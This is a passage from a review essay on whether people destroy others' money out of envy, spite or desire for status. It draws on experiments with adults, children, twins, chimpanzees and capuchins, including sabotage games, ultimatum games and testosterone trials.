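Bruttel and colleagues suggest that the experiment may not have made people envious, perhaps because they accept inequality when it comes from a random draw. This is hard to believe of every player, because nine of the 30 who had to learn that their partner had €15 took money away, about €8 each on average. That share is close to the one in Celse's game with random incomes, and about six times the share of Slovak adults in Bauer and colleagues' experiment who destroyed a stranger's money for free when both had the same amount.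 The samples and rules differed, but such a large gap suggests that having less than someone else gives people an extra reason to destroy that person's money.

This experiment came close to a direct test of whether envious people burn more money, since its participants filled in the malicious half of the envy scale and could reduce someone's payoff. However, none of the published regressions tests whether participants with higher scores deducted more. Bruttel and colleagues left personality measures out of their analysis of deductions because they were comparing people who had chosen ignorance with people who had no choice, and expected the two groups to differ in personality.

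The evidence from other games is less direct. Dawes and colleagues asked players about annoyance and anger, which are not necessarily envy, and Buskens and colleagues asked about envy only after all the games.

Dolan (2026), in *Emotional intelligence predicts whether envy leads to self-improvement or hostility*, reports a study in which people who were better at regulating their emotions tended towards benign envy and away from malicious envy. But among the 448 people in Bruttel and colleagues' experiment, malicious envy had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the habit of controlling emotions by thinking differently about a situation. The results might differ because the first study measured skill at regulating emotions, while the second measured a habit.

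### One envy or two

Some psychologists deny that there are two kinds of envy. Cohen-Charash and Larson (2017), in *An Emotion Divided*, argue that the distinction confuses envy with its results. In their view, envy is a single emotion that can lead people to improve themselves or to attack others, depending on their personality and situation. Tai and colleagues objected similarly in 2012, writing that confusing what envy is with what it does "verges on the tautological".

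Van de Ven replies that an emotion includes an urge to act, so two emotions with opposite urges are different emotions. Fear, for example, would hardly be fear without an urge to escape. He accepts that both kinds of envy are pain at another person's good fortune, just as armchairs and stools are both chairs. He thinks researchers can study envy in general if they want to know how people feel after an unfavourable comparison, but need to distinguish the two kinds if they want to predict behaviour.

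The charge of circularity is fair for some of the evidence. If researchers sort people partly by whether they wanted to hurt someone, they cannot then present the wish to hurt as a discovery about the hostile group. The charge is less fair when the outcome is well outside the definition, as marathon times are. Van de Ven also cites Falcon (2015), who found two categories using taxometric analysis, which tests whether people fall into distinct types or vary along a continuum. This addresses the main weakness of the latent class analysis. Differences in attention are further evidence for two kinds of envy, since maliciously envious people focus more on the envied person and benignly envious people more on what that person has.

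Whether an advantage is deserved affects which kind of envy people feel, and both sides of the dispute over whether envy is one emotion or two can explain this finding. An undeserved advantage could produce a different emotion, as the two-envy view holds, or make the same emotion more likely to end in hostility, as the single-envy view holds. Crusius, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Envy*, brought supporters of both views together to compare them. They describe the single-envy view as holding that envy is hostile in nature even when it leads to harmless behaviour. The two views differ most clearly on this point, because on the two-envy view benign envy has no hostility to overcome.

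A separate objection is that benign envy is not envy at all. *Envy and Us* argues that the term refers to a combination of attitudes, including admiration for a person and desire for what that person has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Envy*, a person with hostile envy thinks it is bad that her rival has something she lacks, while a person with benign envy thinks only that it is bad that she lacks it.

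Van de Ven points out that benign envy, unlike admiration, is painful, and that the two correlated at only 0.17 in one of his studies. This shows that benign envy is more than admiration. But wanting something you don't have can also hurt, so a mixture of admiration and frustrated desire might feel much like benign envy.

Which side is right matters little for explaining destruction, because both accept that people can suffer from being behind without wanting to make anyone else worse off. A high α in the Fehr–Schmidt model combines the pain of being behind with a willingness to relieve it by destroying someone's money, but the psychological evidence suggests that many people feel the pain without much willingness to destroy.

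### Pleasure in someone else's misfortune

*Schadenfreude* is pleasure at another person's misfortune. *There are two types of envy; only one is associated with schadenfreude* (Jarrett, 2015) gives the example of a colleague who gets yet another bonus and then trips over in front of the whole office. Early studies disagreed about whether envy increases schadenfreude. Van de Ven explains that the studies that found a link had measured envy with questions about hostility, while those that found none had asked about wanting what the other person had. He and his colleagues later found that malicious envy was associated with schadenfreude even after they controlled for dislike, resentment and feelings of inferiority, while benign envy was not.

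Enjoying a colleague's fall differs from spite, because the observer doesn't cause the fall and pays nothing to see it. Many people who would laugh might refuse to trip him, and fewer would pay to do it than would do it for free. Brain-imaging studies of envy and schadenfreude, such as the one by Takahashi and colleagues (2009), cannot establish spite, because brain activity does not show what a person would give up to cause the misfortune.

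### What questionnaires and games can each show

Questionnaires can reveal hostility that people never act on. Van de Ven notes that someone who envies a popular colleague may hide her ill will to protect her reputation. An experiment that measures only behaviour would not detect it. Questionnaires can also ask about envy of grades, talent and friendships, and about people the participant knows, whereas most games use money and anonymous strangers. Using strangers may understate envy, which is stronger towards people similar to oneself, but it also removes the affection that can keep envy benign.

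One weakness of questionnaires is that people dislike admitting to malicious envy. Van de Ven advises researchers to ask whether someone is "a little" envious, because more people will then say yes. The average malicious score among Bruttel and colleagues' participants was 2.23 on a scale from 1 to 6. Most of them may not have been very hostile, or they may not have wanted to look hostile. Unlike a questionnaire, where every answer costs the same, a game with real money gives people a reason to act on their feelings, and the price they are willing to pay shows how much those feelings are worth to them.

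The envy scale also does not separate envy from spite. A person who dislikes other people's gains in general would want superior people to lose their advantage, and she could agree that "Seeing other people's achievements makes me resent them" without being worse off than they are. An experimenter could test this by having people fill in the scale and then play two unilateral games, one with a richer stranger and one with a stranger who has the same amount as they do. If people with high malicious scores destroy more than others even in the second game, the scale measures more than envy.

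## Experiments on rank, competition and testosterone

A person who wants to rank above others can do better herself or make them do worse. If she harms them only to get ahead, she isn't spiteful, because their loss is a means to an end. Many people will pay to sabotage a rival even when a higher rank earns them nothing. But people also destroy money after a contest has ended, when doing so can no longer change who won. Testosterone, which some researchers have linked to concern for status, had no detectable effect on how men played the ultimatum game in the largest trial so far.

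### Why pulling someone down works

Rank is zero-sum, because nobody can move up unless someone else moves down. Suppose three people score 30, 25 and 20 on a task. The second can take first place by one point if she scores 6 more points or removes 6 from the leader's score. If she cares only about rank, she will choose whichever takes less effort or money.

Raising one's own score is more efficient than sabotage when there are several rivals to pass. Suppose someone has 20 points and the two people above her have 25 and 30. She can come first by gaining 11 points, or by removing 11 from the leader and 6 from the second person, a total of 17. If adding a point costs the same as removing one, someone who only wants a higher rank should therefore use sabotage mainly against the person just above her. A spiteful person might also sabotage people below her, although this wouldn't improve her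 rank.

### Sabotage when rank earns nothing

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, tested whether people would sabotage others for rank alone. They put 585 undergraduates in Rennes and Lyon into groups of three, with new groups in each of ten periods. In every period, each student received €1 regardless of their work and had two minutes to decode numbers into letters. The task was deliberately dull, and students could read magazines instead.

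In one version of the experiment, students saw only their own score. In a second, they saw the scores and ranks of everyone in their group. In a third, students who had seen the ranks could buy up to 20 extra points for themselves at 5 cents each. In a fourth, they could instead pay 5 cents for each point they removed from another student's score, up to 20 points per person. Students whose points were removed lost no money and did not learn who had removed them. New group members could see how often each student had finished first and last.

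| | Score from work | Final score | Periods with no work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 23.2 | 23.2 | 7.8% |
| Ranks shown | 28.8 | 28.8 | 0.6% |
| Ranks shown, can buy points | 28.1 | 29.0 | 6.2% |
| Ranks shown, can sabotage | 25.5 | 25.1 | 8.2% |

Students worked harder when they could see their ranks, but much of this improvement disappeared when they could sabotage one another. Sabotage directly removed only about 0.4 points per student per period, while students' own work earned them 3.3 points less than in the version with ranks but no sabotage. Some may have seen little point in building up a score that others could reduce, or disliked working in a hostile group.

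In the sabotage version, 35% of students sabotaged someone at least once in the ten periods, though only about 7% did so in any one period. Those who sabotaged spent an average of 20 cents of their €1 wage on it. When students could buy points instead, 35% bought them at least once, and about 15% did so in any one period.

These figures do not measure the share of students who preferred honest effort. Everyone could work, and students in the sabotage version did at least some work in about 92% of periods. Those who scored more tended to sabotage more, up to a point, so sabotage was not simply a substitute for work. No student could choose between buying points and sabotage, because Charness and colleagues offered them in separate sessions.

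### Evidence that the students wanted rank

Students mainly sabotaged the person ranked immediately above them or someone with the same score. We would expect this from people who want a higher rank, because a small amount of sabotage can break a tie or move them up one place. Charness and colleagues argue that people who were simply nasty would sabotage higher- and lower-ranked students alike.

However, everyone who could sabotage also saw the ranks, so no group could sabotage without seeing them. The best causal evidence comes from another version, where the leader's screen showed a gold medal and the last person's showed a donkey hat. The share of students who sabotaged someone at least once rose from 35% to 51%, and the average amount of sabotage more than doubled. The medals and hats did not make students work harder; if anything, they worked slightly less.

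Sabotage remained common when students knew the others' scores only to within two points, and so could not be sure how much sabotage would change their rank. In that version, 50% of students sabotaged someone at least once.

Some of the sabotage was revenge. Students who had lost points in one period sabotaged more in the next, even though they were in a new group and did not know who had attacked them. The sabotage could have started from a wish for status and then spread through retaliation.

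Students sabotaged less when the other two came from their own school, but they bought more points for themselves. This suggests they cared about their rank among schoolmates but preferred not to harm them. Students who finished low in one period also tended to work harder in the next. Concern for rank can therefore lead to effort or hostility, just as envy can lead people to try to catch up with someone or to wish that person would fail.

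The victims in this experiment lost no money, so it did not measure the destruction of other people's payoffs. A student willing to spend 20 cents to deprive a rival of a medal might not be willing to take the rival's wages.

### Last place and reversed ranks

People may mind being last more than having other low ranks, which Kuziemko and colleagues (2014) call *last-place aversion*. The French experiment fits this, since Charness and colleagues say some students may have paid only when they risked finishing last. Others may have paid only when they were close to first. In a group of three, someone who escapes last place also moves up to second, so we can't tell whether she wanted to avoid the bottom or simply to rank higher.

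Last-place aversion and envy of the rich predict different targets. Suppose three players have 10, 12 and 20, and the poorest can pay 1 to remove 4 from someone else. If she removes it from the player with 12, she has 9 and that player has 8, so she is no longer last. If she removes it from the richest, she is still last. Players in money-burning games usually removed the most from the richest, so last-place aversion is a poor explanation for most of what they did.

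Xie and colleagues (2017) argue that people may also be reluctant to change who is ahead of whom, which would limit how much they reduce others' payoffs. Suppose a player with 10 faces a stranger with 20, and each payment of 1 removes 6 from the stranger. After two payments, both have 8. A third would leave the player with 7 and the stranger with 2. Someone who dislikes reversing ranks would refuse to make the third payment. So would someone who is envious or inequality-averse, because the payoffs are already equal. A player who is spiteful or wants to come first might make it.

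The third payment would therefore be a good way to separate envy from status-seeking and spite, but several experiments did not allow it. In the unequal games run by Celse, Bruttel and colleagues, and Staněk and colleagues, the poorer player could reduce the richer player's money only until they were equal. These experiments cannot show how many of the players who destroyed money would have liked to overtake the richer player.

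### Destroying money after the contest is over

Destroying a rival's money after a contest has ended cannot improve anyone's result. In *Competition-induced punishment of winners and losers*, Jauernig, Uhl and Luetge (2016) had pairs compete at fast calculation and then let participants burn part of someone's endowment. They varied whether the target was the participant's own opponent or someone else, and whether the target had won or lost.

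Winners lost about as much money to other winners as to losers. Losers lost more to winners than to other losers. The winners who attacked them tended to be those who had won most clearly, and the losers who attacked them were particularly frustrated.

Envy could explain why losers attacked winners, but not why clear winners attacked losers. A wish to come first doesn't explain this either, because burning money could not change who had won. The winners may have wanted a larger lead in money as well, or enjoyed showing their superiority. They may also have been afraid, because players could punish each other (Bahnerth, 2023, *Destructive behaviour of females and males after competition*).

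Jauernig and Uhl (2019), in *Spite and preemptive retaliation after tournaments*, tried to separate fear from spite as motives for attacking opponents. They let participants make a visible, binding commitment not to attack, so that their opponents had nothing to fear. Fear of attack was an important motive, but participants also often attacked people who could not harm them. Jauernig and Uhl conclude that spite caused much of the destruction.

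In first-strike games without a contest beforehand, players almost never attacked a defenceless opponent. Competition may explain the difference. Jauernig and Uhl found substantial destruction when participants saw a situation as competitive, and Jeon and Mago add that this perception could be enough without actual competition. Seeing someone as a rival may therefore make people hostile to that person even after the contest ends.

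"Spite" may be too narrow a name for this hostility, though, because the binding commitment removed fear as a motive, but not the wish for a larger lead.

Bahnerth studied a similar situation in an online survey with 158 responses that mainly compared men and women. Women destroyed more after winning and against strong opponents, but the results were not statistically significant, so they neither confirm nor contradict the earlier findings about winners.

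In a two-round contest studied by Necker, first-round losers cheated more in the second round, while winners tended to cheat less. Losers also increased their effort more than winners, so, as in the French experiment, falling behind led people to try both honest and dishonest ways of catching up.

### Testosterone and the ultimatum game

In many species, males with more testosterone compete harder for dominance. Burnham (2007), in *High-testosterone men reject low ultimatum game offers*, suggested that men with high testosterone might see a low offer as a challenge and reject it. He tested this with 26 male graduate students at Harvard who had studied game theory. Proposers had to offer either $25 or $5 out of $40. Before roles were randomly assigned, each man said what he would offer as proposer and whether he would accept $5 as responder.

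Burnham estimated each man's usual testosterone level from saliva taken on three other days. The six men who rejected the $5 offer averaged 383 picomoles per litre, compared with 251 for the 20 who accepted. Five of the seven men with the highest levels rejected the offer, but only one of the other 19 did.

A man who rejected $5 cost the proposer $35, so the price of destruction was 1/7. A spiteful responder would reject if his σ were above 1/7, and an envious one if his α were above 1/6. The proposer could also have offered $25, which made the $5 offer look unkind. Burnham's result therefore doesn't show whether men with high testosterone were more spiteful, more envious or quicker to take offence. A correlation among 26 men also can't show that testosterone made them reject the offer.

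Researchers can test causation by giving people testosterone or a placebo, but small experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game* (2009), Zak, Kurzban and colleagues reported that 25 men were 27% less generous on testosterone than on a placebo. In an experiment by Eisenegger and colleagues, women given testosterone made higher offers.

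Other researchers have suggested that the effects depend on who is involved:

- *Endogenous testosterone correlates with parochial altruism in relation to costly punishment* reports that men with high testosterone rejected more unfair offers from outsiders than from members of their own group, while men with low testosterone showed no clear difference.
- Inoue, Takahashi and colleagues (2017), in *Testosterone promotes either dominance or submissiveness in the Ultimatum Game*, argue that the effect depends on a player's social rank.
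- *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game* suggests that participants given testosterone may have controlled their urge to punish unfair proposers and taken the money.

These results could all be true, but small studies that test many combinations of hormone, group and rank will also find some patterns by chance.

### A trial with 1,000 men

Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, reported in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*. They randomly gave 1,000 Canadian men aged 18 to 45 either a testosterone nasal gel or a placebo, and neither the men nor the researchers running the sessions knew who had received which. Earlier work had found that this dose raises testosterone in the blood by 60% to 80%. The men began a series of economic games about half an hour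 later. The researchers had published their main hypotheses and planned analyses before looking at the data.

Testosterone increased the share of unfair offers that men rejected by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 5.6) and their own offers by about 5 cents out of $10 (−9 to 19 cents). Both intervals include zero. Testosterone also had no detectable effect on how much the men gave away in a dictator game or on whether they chose to be paid by competing. Any effects of a single dose on these choices are therefore probably small.

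The trial also did not support Burnham's correlation, since men with more testosterone before the dose were not significantly more likely to reject unfair offers. Dreber and colleagues warn that their saliva measurements were less reliable than blood tests, but they cite a study of 1,002 people that measured testosterone in hair and also found no association with behaviour in the ultimatum game.

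The trial included only men and could not test the effects of long-term exposure to testosterone or of hormones during development. In a smaller trial of 200 menopausal women, four weeks of testosterone also had no detectable effect on a range of economic choices.

### Generous and hostile ways to gain status

A 2016 result from Dreher and colleagues seemed to link testosterone more directly to status. Men given testosterone were more likely to punish unfair offers and to reward generous ones. Dreber and colleagues describe this as an increase in both negative and positive reciprocity, with no change in ordinary ultimatum rejections.

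Spite could explain the extra punishment but not the extra rewards. In the simple spite function, a higher σ makes a person more willing to pay to lower someone's payoff and less willing to pay to raise it. A desire for status might explain both, because punishing an insult can make a person look strong and rewarding generosity can make her look rich or noble.

The result does not require this explanation, attractive as it is, because testosterone might simply make men react more strongly to how others treat them, whether or not they care about status. Experiments could test this by varying whether anyone is watching. Men who want status in others' eyes should punish and reward more when they have an audience, while men who only want to return good for good and harm for harm need not. *Testosterone eliminates strategic prosocial behavior through impacting choice consistency in healthy males*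 (Kutlikova, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a result that fits badly with the status explanation, because generosity meant to impress others is strategic.

Dreber and colleagues did not repeat Dreher's test of rewards and punishments, so that result still needs a large replication. But they measured how much men returned to someone who had trusted them with money, which is also a form of positive reciprocity. Testosterone changed the share returned by only 0.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. They also predicted that men who wanted status would be less put off by a high price of giving to charity, since expensive gifts are more impressive, but they found no evidence that testosterone had this effect.

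The idea that people can seek status in generous or hostile ways does not depend on testosterone. Dreber and colleagues cite work by Hardy and Van Vugt, who found that altruism brings more status when it involves a greater sacrifice. Bauer and colleagues' experiments suggest that open destruction is unlikely to win admiration. In the French experiment, however, others could see a student's rank but not whom she had sabotaged. Someone who wants others' regard is most likely to turn to sabotage in this kind of situation, because she can enjoy the rank without the disapproval.

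### Destruction that status does not explain

The desire for status best explains much of the sabotage in the French experiment, where a third to a half of students paid small sums to lower someone else's standing. It can also explain why people attack rivals who are tied with them or just ahead. Its role is much less clear in games where people destroy money.

Jeon and Mago cite research that describes antisocial punishment as a successful way to establish status. Punishment in Herrmann and colleagues' public goods game was anonymous, so punishers there could not have gained status through a personal reputation.

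Anonymous players may still privately want to come first, but that would not explain why poorer players reduce gaps they cannot reverse, or why clear winners attack losers. Wanting to be as far ahead, or as little behind, as possible could explain both, but experimenters cannot distinguish this motive from spite in a two-player game over money.

A contest over points could better separate the desire for rank from the desire to harm a rival. Two players would compete for rank, and the one behind could either buy points for herself or remove the same number from her rival at the same price. Someone who cared only about her rank or lead would have no reason to prefer either option. If many people consistently chose to remove their rival's points, especially if they paid extra to do so, they would seem to want the rival's loss for its own sake.

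## Evidence from children, twins and chimpanzees

Adults who destroy a stranger's money may have been born with some hostility to others' gains, or they may have learned it. An artificial agent built by copying innate human drives would have only the inborn part. In every society where researchers have looked, children give up rewards to stop another child from getting more, which suggests that this behaviour is partly innate. But the innate part may be a sensitivity to having less than others rather than a wish to harm them. Chimpanzees take revenge on thieves but don't seem to mind a neighbour who merely has more food.

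### When children start to mind

In the simplest test, a child chooses between one reward for each child and an option that gives her one and another child two. She gets the same either way, so choosing the equal option only reduces what the other child gets. *The effects of intergroup competition on prosocial behaviors in young children* reports that 52% of children aged about three chose the equal option, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 67% of children aged about six.

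Children seem to want to prevent a partner's gain before they are willing to give anything up to do so. In *Exploring disadvantageous inequality aversion in children*, four-year-olds preferred equal numbers of stickers but would not give up their own to get them. Six-year-olds were more willing to give up stickers, mainly to stop a partner from getting many more than they did. The researchers attributed this to a growing sensitivity to comparison. But if the child gives up the same number of stickers either way, preventing a larger gap also denies the partner more stickers for each one given up, so a purely spiteful child would respond to the size of the gap too.

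*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* reports that children start a little earlier, with those as young as four giving up rewards to reject unequal splits in every culture studied so far.

*There Is No Joy like Malicious Joy* reports signs of schadenfreude even in children as young as 24 months when a situation that had made them jealous ended. Relief that the jealousy was over could explain this, and the children had not caused the misfortune.

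### Frustration, spite and the wish to be ahead

Many studies of older children use the Inequity Game, in which one child accepts or rejects a split between herself and a partner. If she rejects it, neither child gets anything. The game resembles the ultimatum game, except that the partner did not propose the split and so has done nothing to deserve punishment.

In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, children of all ages sometimes rejected the smaller share even when no other child was there to receive the larger one. They may have been frustrated at seeing a better reward that they couldn't have. They rejected more often when a partner was present, so comparison with another child also mattered.

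McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken (2014) tested whether children aged four to nine reject unequal splits out of frustration or hostility. In one version, rejecting the split deprived the other child of the better reward. In another, the other child already had that reward, so only the child who rejected lost anything. Children rejected more often in the first version, a difference that frustration does not explain.

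McAuliffe and colleagues call this motive spite, but envy explains it equally well. When the partner keeps the reward, as in the impunity game, rejecting a split only widens the gap, so envy gives no reason to reject it.

The adults in the same experiment made no such distinction. In the Utrecht experiment, adults rejected far more unfair offers when the proposer would lose money too, but there the proposer had chosen the unfair split. Adults may want to hurt people who treat them badly, while young children also want to take something from a child who has just been lucky.

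In Sheskin, Bloom and Wynn (2014), five- and six-year-olds gave up some of their own reward to make sure that another child ended up with less than they had. Neither envy nor inequality aversion explains this, so these children must have wanted either to be ahead or to make the other child worse off.

Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, tested 120 Finnish children aged four to eight. From age five, the children preferred throwing a spare item away to keeping it and having more than someone else.

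Children may turn down an advantage partly for show. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, eight- and nine-year-olds did so only when their partner was present. A child can want both to be ahead and to look fair, and which of these they act on may depend on the situation.

### Spiteful choices from age 8 to 17

The best evidence on how spite changes with age comes from Austria. Fehr, Glätzle-Rützler and Sutter (2013), in *The development of egalitarianism, altruism, spite and parochialism in childhood and adolescence*, had 717 pupils in Tyrol make three choices about money for themselves and an anonymous pupil of the same age. Writing the chooser's points first, the choices were:

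- (1, 1) or (1, 0)
- (1, 1) or (1, 2)
- (1, 1) or (2, 0)

Fehr and colleagues call a pupil spiteful if she chose (1, 0), then (1, 1), then (2, 0). She gave the other pupil as little as possible every time, and it never cost her anything. For some pupils the other person was a classmate, and for others a pupil at another school. The share of spiteful pupils fell with age:

| Age | All pupils | Towards a classmate | Towards a pupil at another school |
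|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 42% | 41% | 44% |
| 10–11 | 26% | 24% | 28% |
| 12–13 | 23% | 17% | 33% |
| 14–15 | 17% | 7% | 30% |
| 16–17 | 14% | 11% | 18% |

Over the same ages, the share of altruistic pupils, who gave the other person as much as possible in the two free choices, rose from 17% to 60%.

Because pupils lost no points by choosing spitefully, some of them might not have cared how many points the other child got. A pupil who tossed a coin in the first two choices and took the 2 points in the third would look spiteful a quarter of the time. But she would choose (1, 0) and then (1, 2) just as often, which fits none of the types. Only about 4% of the youngest pupils fitted no type, so random choices can explain only about 4 of the 42 percentage points.

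The 42% figure is less secure for two other reasons. It comes from only 71 children, because 17 of the 88 youngest were left out after wrongly answering a question about the rules, although Fehr and colleagues say that including such pupils does not change the pattern. The children's choices also depended on the reward. With money, 46% of the youngest children chose (1, 0) over (1, 1). In an unpublished experiment with sweets, only 21% did, so at most 21% could have counted as spiteful. If the choice reflected a fixed dislike of other children's gains, switching from money to sweets should not have halved the share who made it. Perhaps money made the choice feel more like a contest.

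Fehr and colleagues also point out that the choices they gave pupils cannot distinguish spite from competitiveness. Some of the decline may therefore be in competitiveness rather than spite.

Spite towards classmates fell from 41% at ages 8–9 to 7% at ages 14–15, but spite towards pupils at other schools was no lower at 14–15 than at 10–11. Children seem to have learned, or become more inclined, to treat members of their own group well first. If they had simply lost a general urge to harm as they matured, spite should have fallen at a similar rate towards both groups.

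Each age group was made up of different pupils, so the decline could partly reflect differences between classes. But it fits earlier work with younger children. Fehr and colleagues cite a 2008 study of 229 children in which about 20% of three- and four-year-olds and 60% of seven- and eight-year-olds consistently chose equality.

### Children in seven societies

If children learned from their culture to dislike getting less than others, children in some societies should not have this dislike. Blake and colleagues (2015) tested this by having children aged 4 to 15 play the Inequity Game in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies rejected splits that gave them less than their partner. Only older children in Canada, Uganda and the United States rejected splits that gave them more.

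The dislike of being behind is therefore more likely to be innate than the dislike of being ahead. But these children had all grown up with other children and had probably competed with them for food, toys and attention, so they could all have learned to dislike being behind.

Differences between societies also depend on the task. *Is Distributional Justice Equivalent to Prosocial Sharing in Children's Cognition?* describes research in which American children threw spare items away to avoid an unfair division, while Ugandan children tended to divide them unequally. Ugandan children therefore seem tolerant of inequality in this research, although they seemed averse to having an advantage in another study. The American children destroyed something useful, presumably without wishing anyone ill.

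### Twins in the ultimatum game

Researchers use twin studies to test whether genetic differences explain why some people reject unfair offers and others accept them. In *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior*, Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues (2007) had Swedish twins play the ultimatum game for real money (324 pairs, according to Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes*). They estimate that genes account for more than 40% of the variation in rejection behaviour, and that the environment twins share, such as their upbringing, accounts for very little.

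Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the usual model, a² is the share of variation due to genes whose effects simply add up, and c² is the share due to the environment that both twins have in common. The correlations between twins should then be:

identical twins: a² + c²

fraternal twins: a²/2 + c²

The correlation was 0.39 for identical twins (interval 0.26 to 0.49) and −0.04 for fraternal twins (−0.25 to 0.18). These numbers fit the model badly. Doubling the difference between the correlations gives an a² of 0.86, which is more than twice the identical twins' correlation and would require a negative c². If c² is zero, the fraternal correlation should be about half of 0.39, or 0.20, which is just above the top of the fraternal twins' interval.

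Chance could account for some of this. So could genes that matter only in combination, because identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins rarely do. Identical twins may also influence each other more, or other people may treat them more alike, in which case the model would count an environmental effect as genetic. The Infinitesimal's *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* gives an example from IQ research, where comparing twins alone put heritability at 0.56, but adding other relatives lowered it to 0.33 and attributed almost as much to cultural transmission.

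Later estimates are of similar size or lower. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied young adult twins in *Born for fairness* and put the genetic share of rejections at 24% to 35%. *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis* gives a genetic share of 41% for people's initial idea of a fair offer, with an interval from 18% to 59%. When the researchers also allowed for shared environment, the lower end of the interval fell to 1%. Some genetic influence seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

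### What heritability does not show

Heritability describes differences between people, so a heritability of 40% does not mean that rejection is 40% innate. An instinct that everyone had to the same degree would have a heritability of zero. The number of legs people have has a heritability close to zero, because genes give almost everybody two and most of the variation comes from accidents. Conversely, reading ability is heritable, although nobody is born able to read.

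Wallace and colleagues, quoted in Natural Rationality's *The Ultimatum Game* (2007), warn that heritability measures genetic variation around an average behaviour and gives no direct evidence about how that behaviour evolved.

Heritability also doesn't show which trait people inherit. The trait could be spite, a dislike of unfairness, a quick temper or a lack of interest in small sums. Most rejecters in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' study seemed fair-minded rather than spiteful, so genes could explain much of the variation in rejections without affecting spite.

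People may also inherit how quickly they learn. *Substantial Heritability* estimates how fast each responder changed her idea of a fair offer as new offers came in, and puts the heritability of this learning rate at 36%. Two people who received the same low offers could therefore end up with different standards because one adjusted faster, and their behaviour would be both learned and heritable.

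A twin study of spite would need a better measure, such as a unilateral game with equal endowments. Because so few people pay to destroy money in that game, the study would need far more than 324 pairs.

### The collapsing table

Chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives, so spite in both species would suggest that our common ancestor was spiteful too. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, tested whether chimpanzees are spiteful with an apparatus that they compare to a money-burning game. A caged chimpanzee faced a table of food and could pull a rope to collapse it, which dropped the food to the floor, out of any chimpanzee's reach.

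Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment* reports that chimpanzees who could see the food but not reach it collapsed the table about 30% of the time, whether or not another chimpanzee was eating the food. The rate was significantly higher when the other chimpanzee had pulled the table away, at 50% according to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*. They almost never collapsed the table while they were eating from it themselves.

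The chimpanzees caused a collapse just as often when nobody was eating as when a neighbour was feeding, so frustration or boredom explains the 30% rate well enough. Without this comparison, a reader might take that rate as a sign of envy or spite. Few of the experiments with adult humans include one.

The chimpanzee also lost almost nothing by destroying the food, which it could not have eaten anyway, so even slight ill will towards a luckier neighbour should have made it do so more often. But the experiment had only two groups, of nine and four animals, and could have missed a small effect.

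Two other experiments suggest that chimpanzees are indifferent to whether others get food. The Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006) describes one in which chimpanzees could pull a rope to deliver food either to another chimpanzee or to an empty room, and they were neither altruistic nor spiteful. In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, they were as likely to block a partner's access to food as to provide it, and soon lost interest in the task when they got nothing from it themselves.

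Revenge seems to be much older and more widespread than spite. *Human and nonhuman norms* describes fish, birds and primates punishing those that harmed them. It adds that chimpanzees in the laboratory have not punished a thief who stole from somebody else.

### Raisins in an ultimatum game

In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (2007), Jensen, Call and Tomasello also had 11 chimpanzees play a version of the ultimatum game. The proposer pulled one of two trays of raisins halfway towards the cages. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat. If the responder left it for a minute, the experimenter took the food away. One tray always held 8 raisins for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The split on the other tray varied, as the alternative did in Falk and colleagues' experiment with people.

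| The proposer's other option | Rejections of the 8/2 offer |
|---|---|
| 5 each | 5% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 7% |
| The same 8/2 split | 11% |
| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the responder | 14% |

Unlike people, the chimpanzees rejected the 8/2 offer least often when the proposer could have split the raisins equally, but the differences between the four games were not statistically significant. They also showed almost no anger, with displays or tantrums in fewer than 2% of trials, compared with 40% when they had food taken from them in an earlier experiment.

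A responder who rejected the 8/2 offer again lost 1/4 as much as the proposer, so few of these animals can have had a σ or α high enough to make rejection worthwhile. A spiteful responder should always reject an offer of nothing, because doing so loses it no food. The chimpanzees rejected these offers only 44% of the time. Habit may partly explain why they accepted the rest, because they also struggled to stop themselves pulling the rod in test trials where it brought them no food.

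Later researchers disputed whether the apparatus was too complicated for chimpanzees to show a sense of fairness. Proctor and colleagues (2013) replaced the trays with two kinds of token, and their chimpanzees chose the equal split more often when they needed the partner's cooperation. Jensen and colleagues replied that the responders in that experiment never refused an offer. The dispute is mainly about whether proposers are fair, but the responders' behavior matters more for spite, and neither experiment gives much evidence that responders would go without food to hurt a proposer.

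### Spiteful capuchins

*Monkeys express spite toward those who have more* (Hathaway, 2016) reports that capuchin monkeys, which are more distantly related to us than chimpanzees are, collapsed a similar table when a partner merely had more food. It made no difference whether the partner had pulled the food over or the experimenter had moved it, according to the Yale Daily News. The capuchins seem to have reacted to the inequality rather than the theft, the reverse of what chimpanzees did.

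If both results are right, people and capuchins may have evolved this hostility separately, or chimpanzees may have lost it. But *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* casts some doubt on the capuchin result. It pooled experiments in which animals could accept or refuse a reward after seeing a partner get a better one, and found no sign that inequality affected them. Refusing food is different from destroying a partner's, so both findings can be true. Still, a single capuchin experiment is weak evidence that spite has a long evolutionary history in primates.

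### A drive to harm or a sensitivity to comparison

Children's hostility could have at least two innate sources. One is a drive to harm, which would make another person's loss rewarding in itself. The other is a sensitivity to comparison, which would make being behind unpleasant and perhaps being ahead pleasant, without any wish to hurt. A child with only this sensitivity could still learn to be hostile. If she feels bad when another child has more, and finds that spoiling the other child's reward makes the feeling go away, she is likely to do it again.

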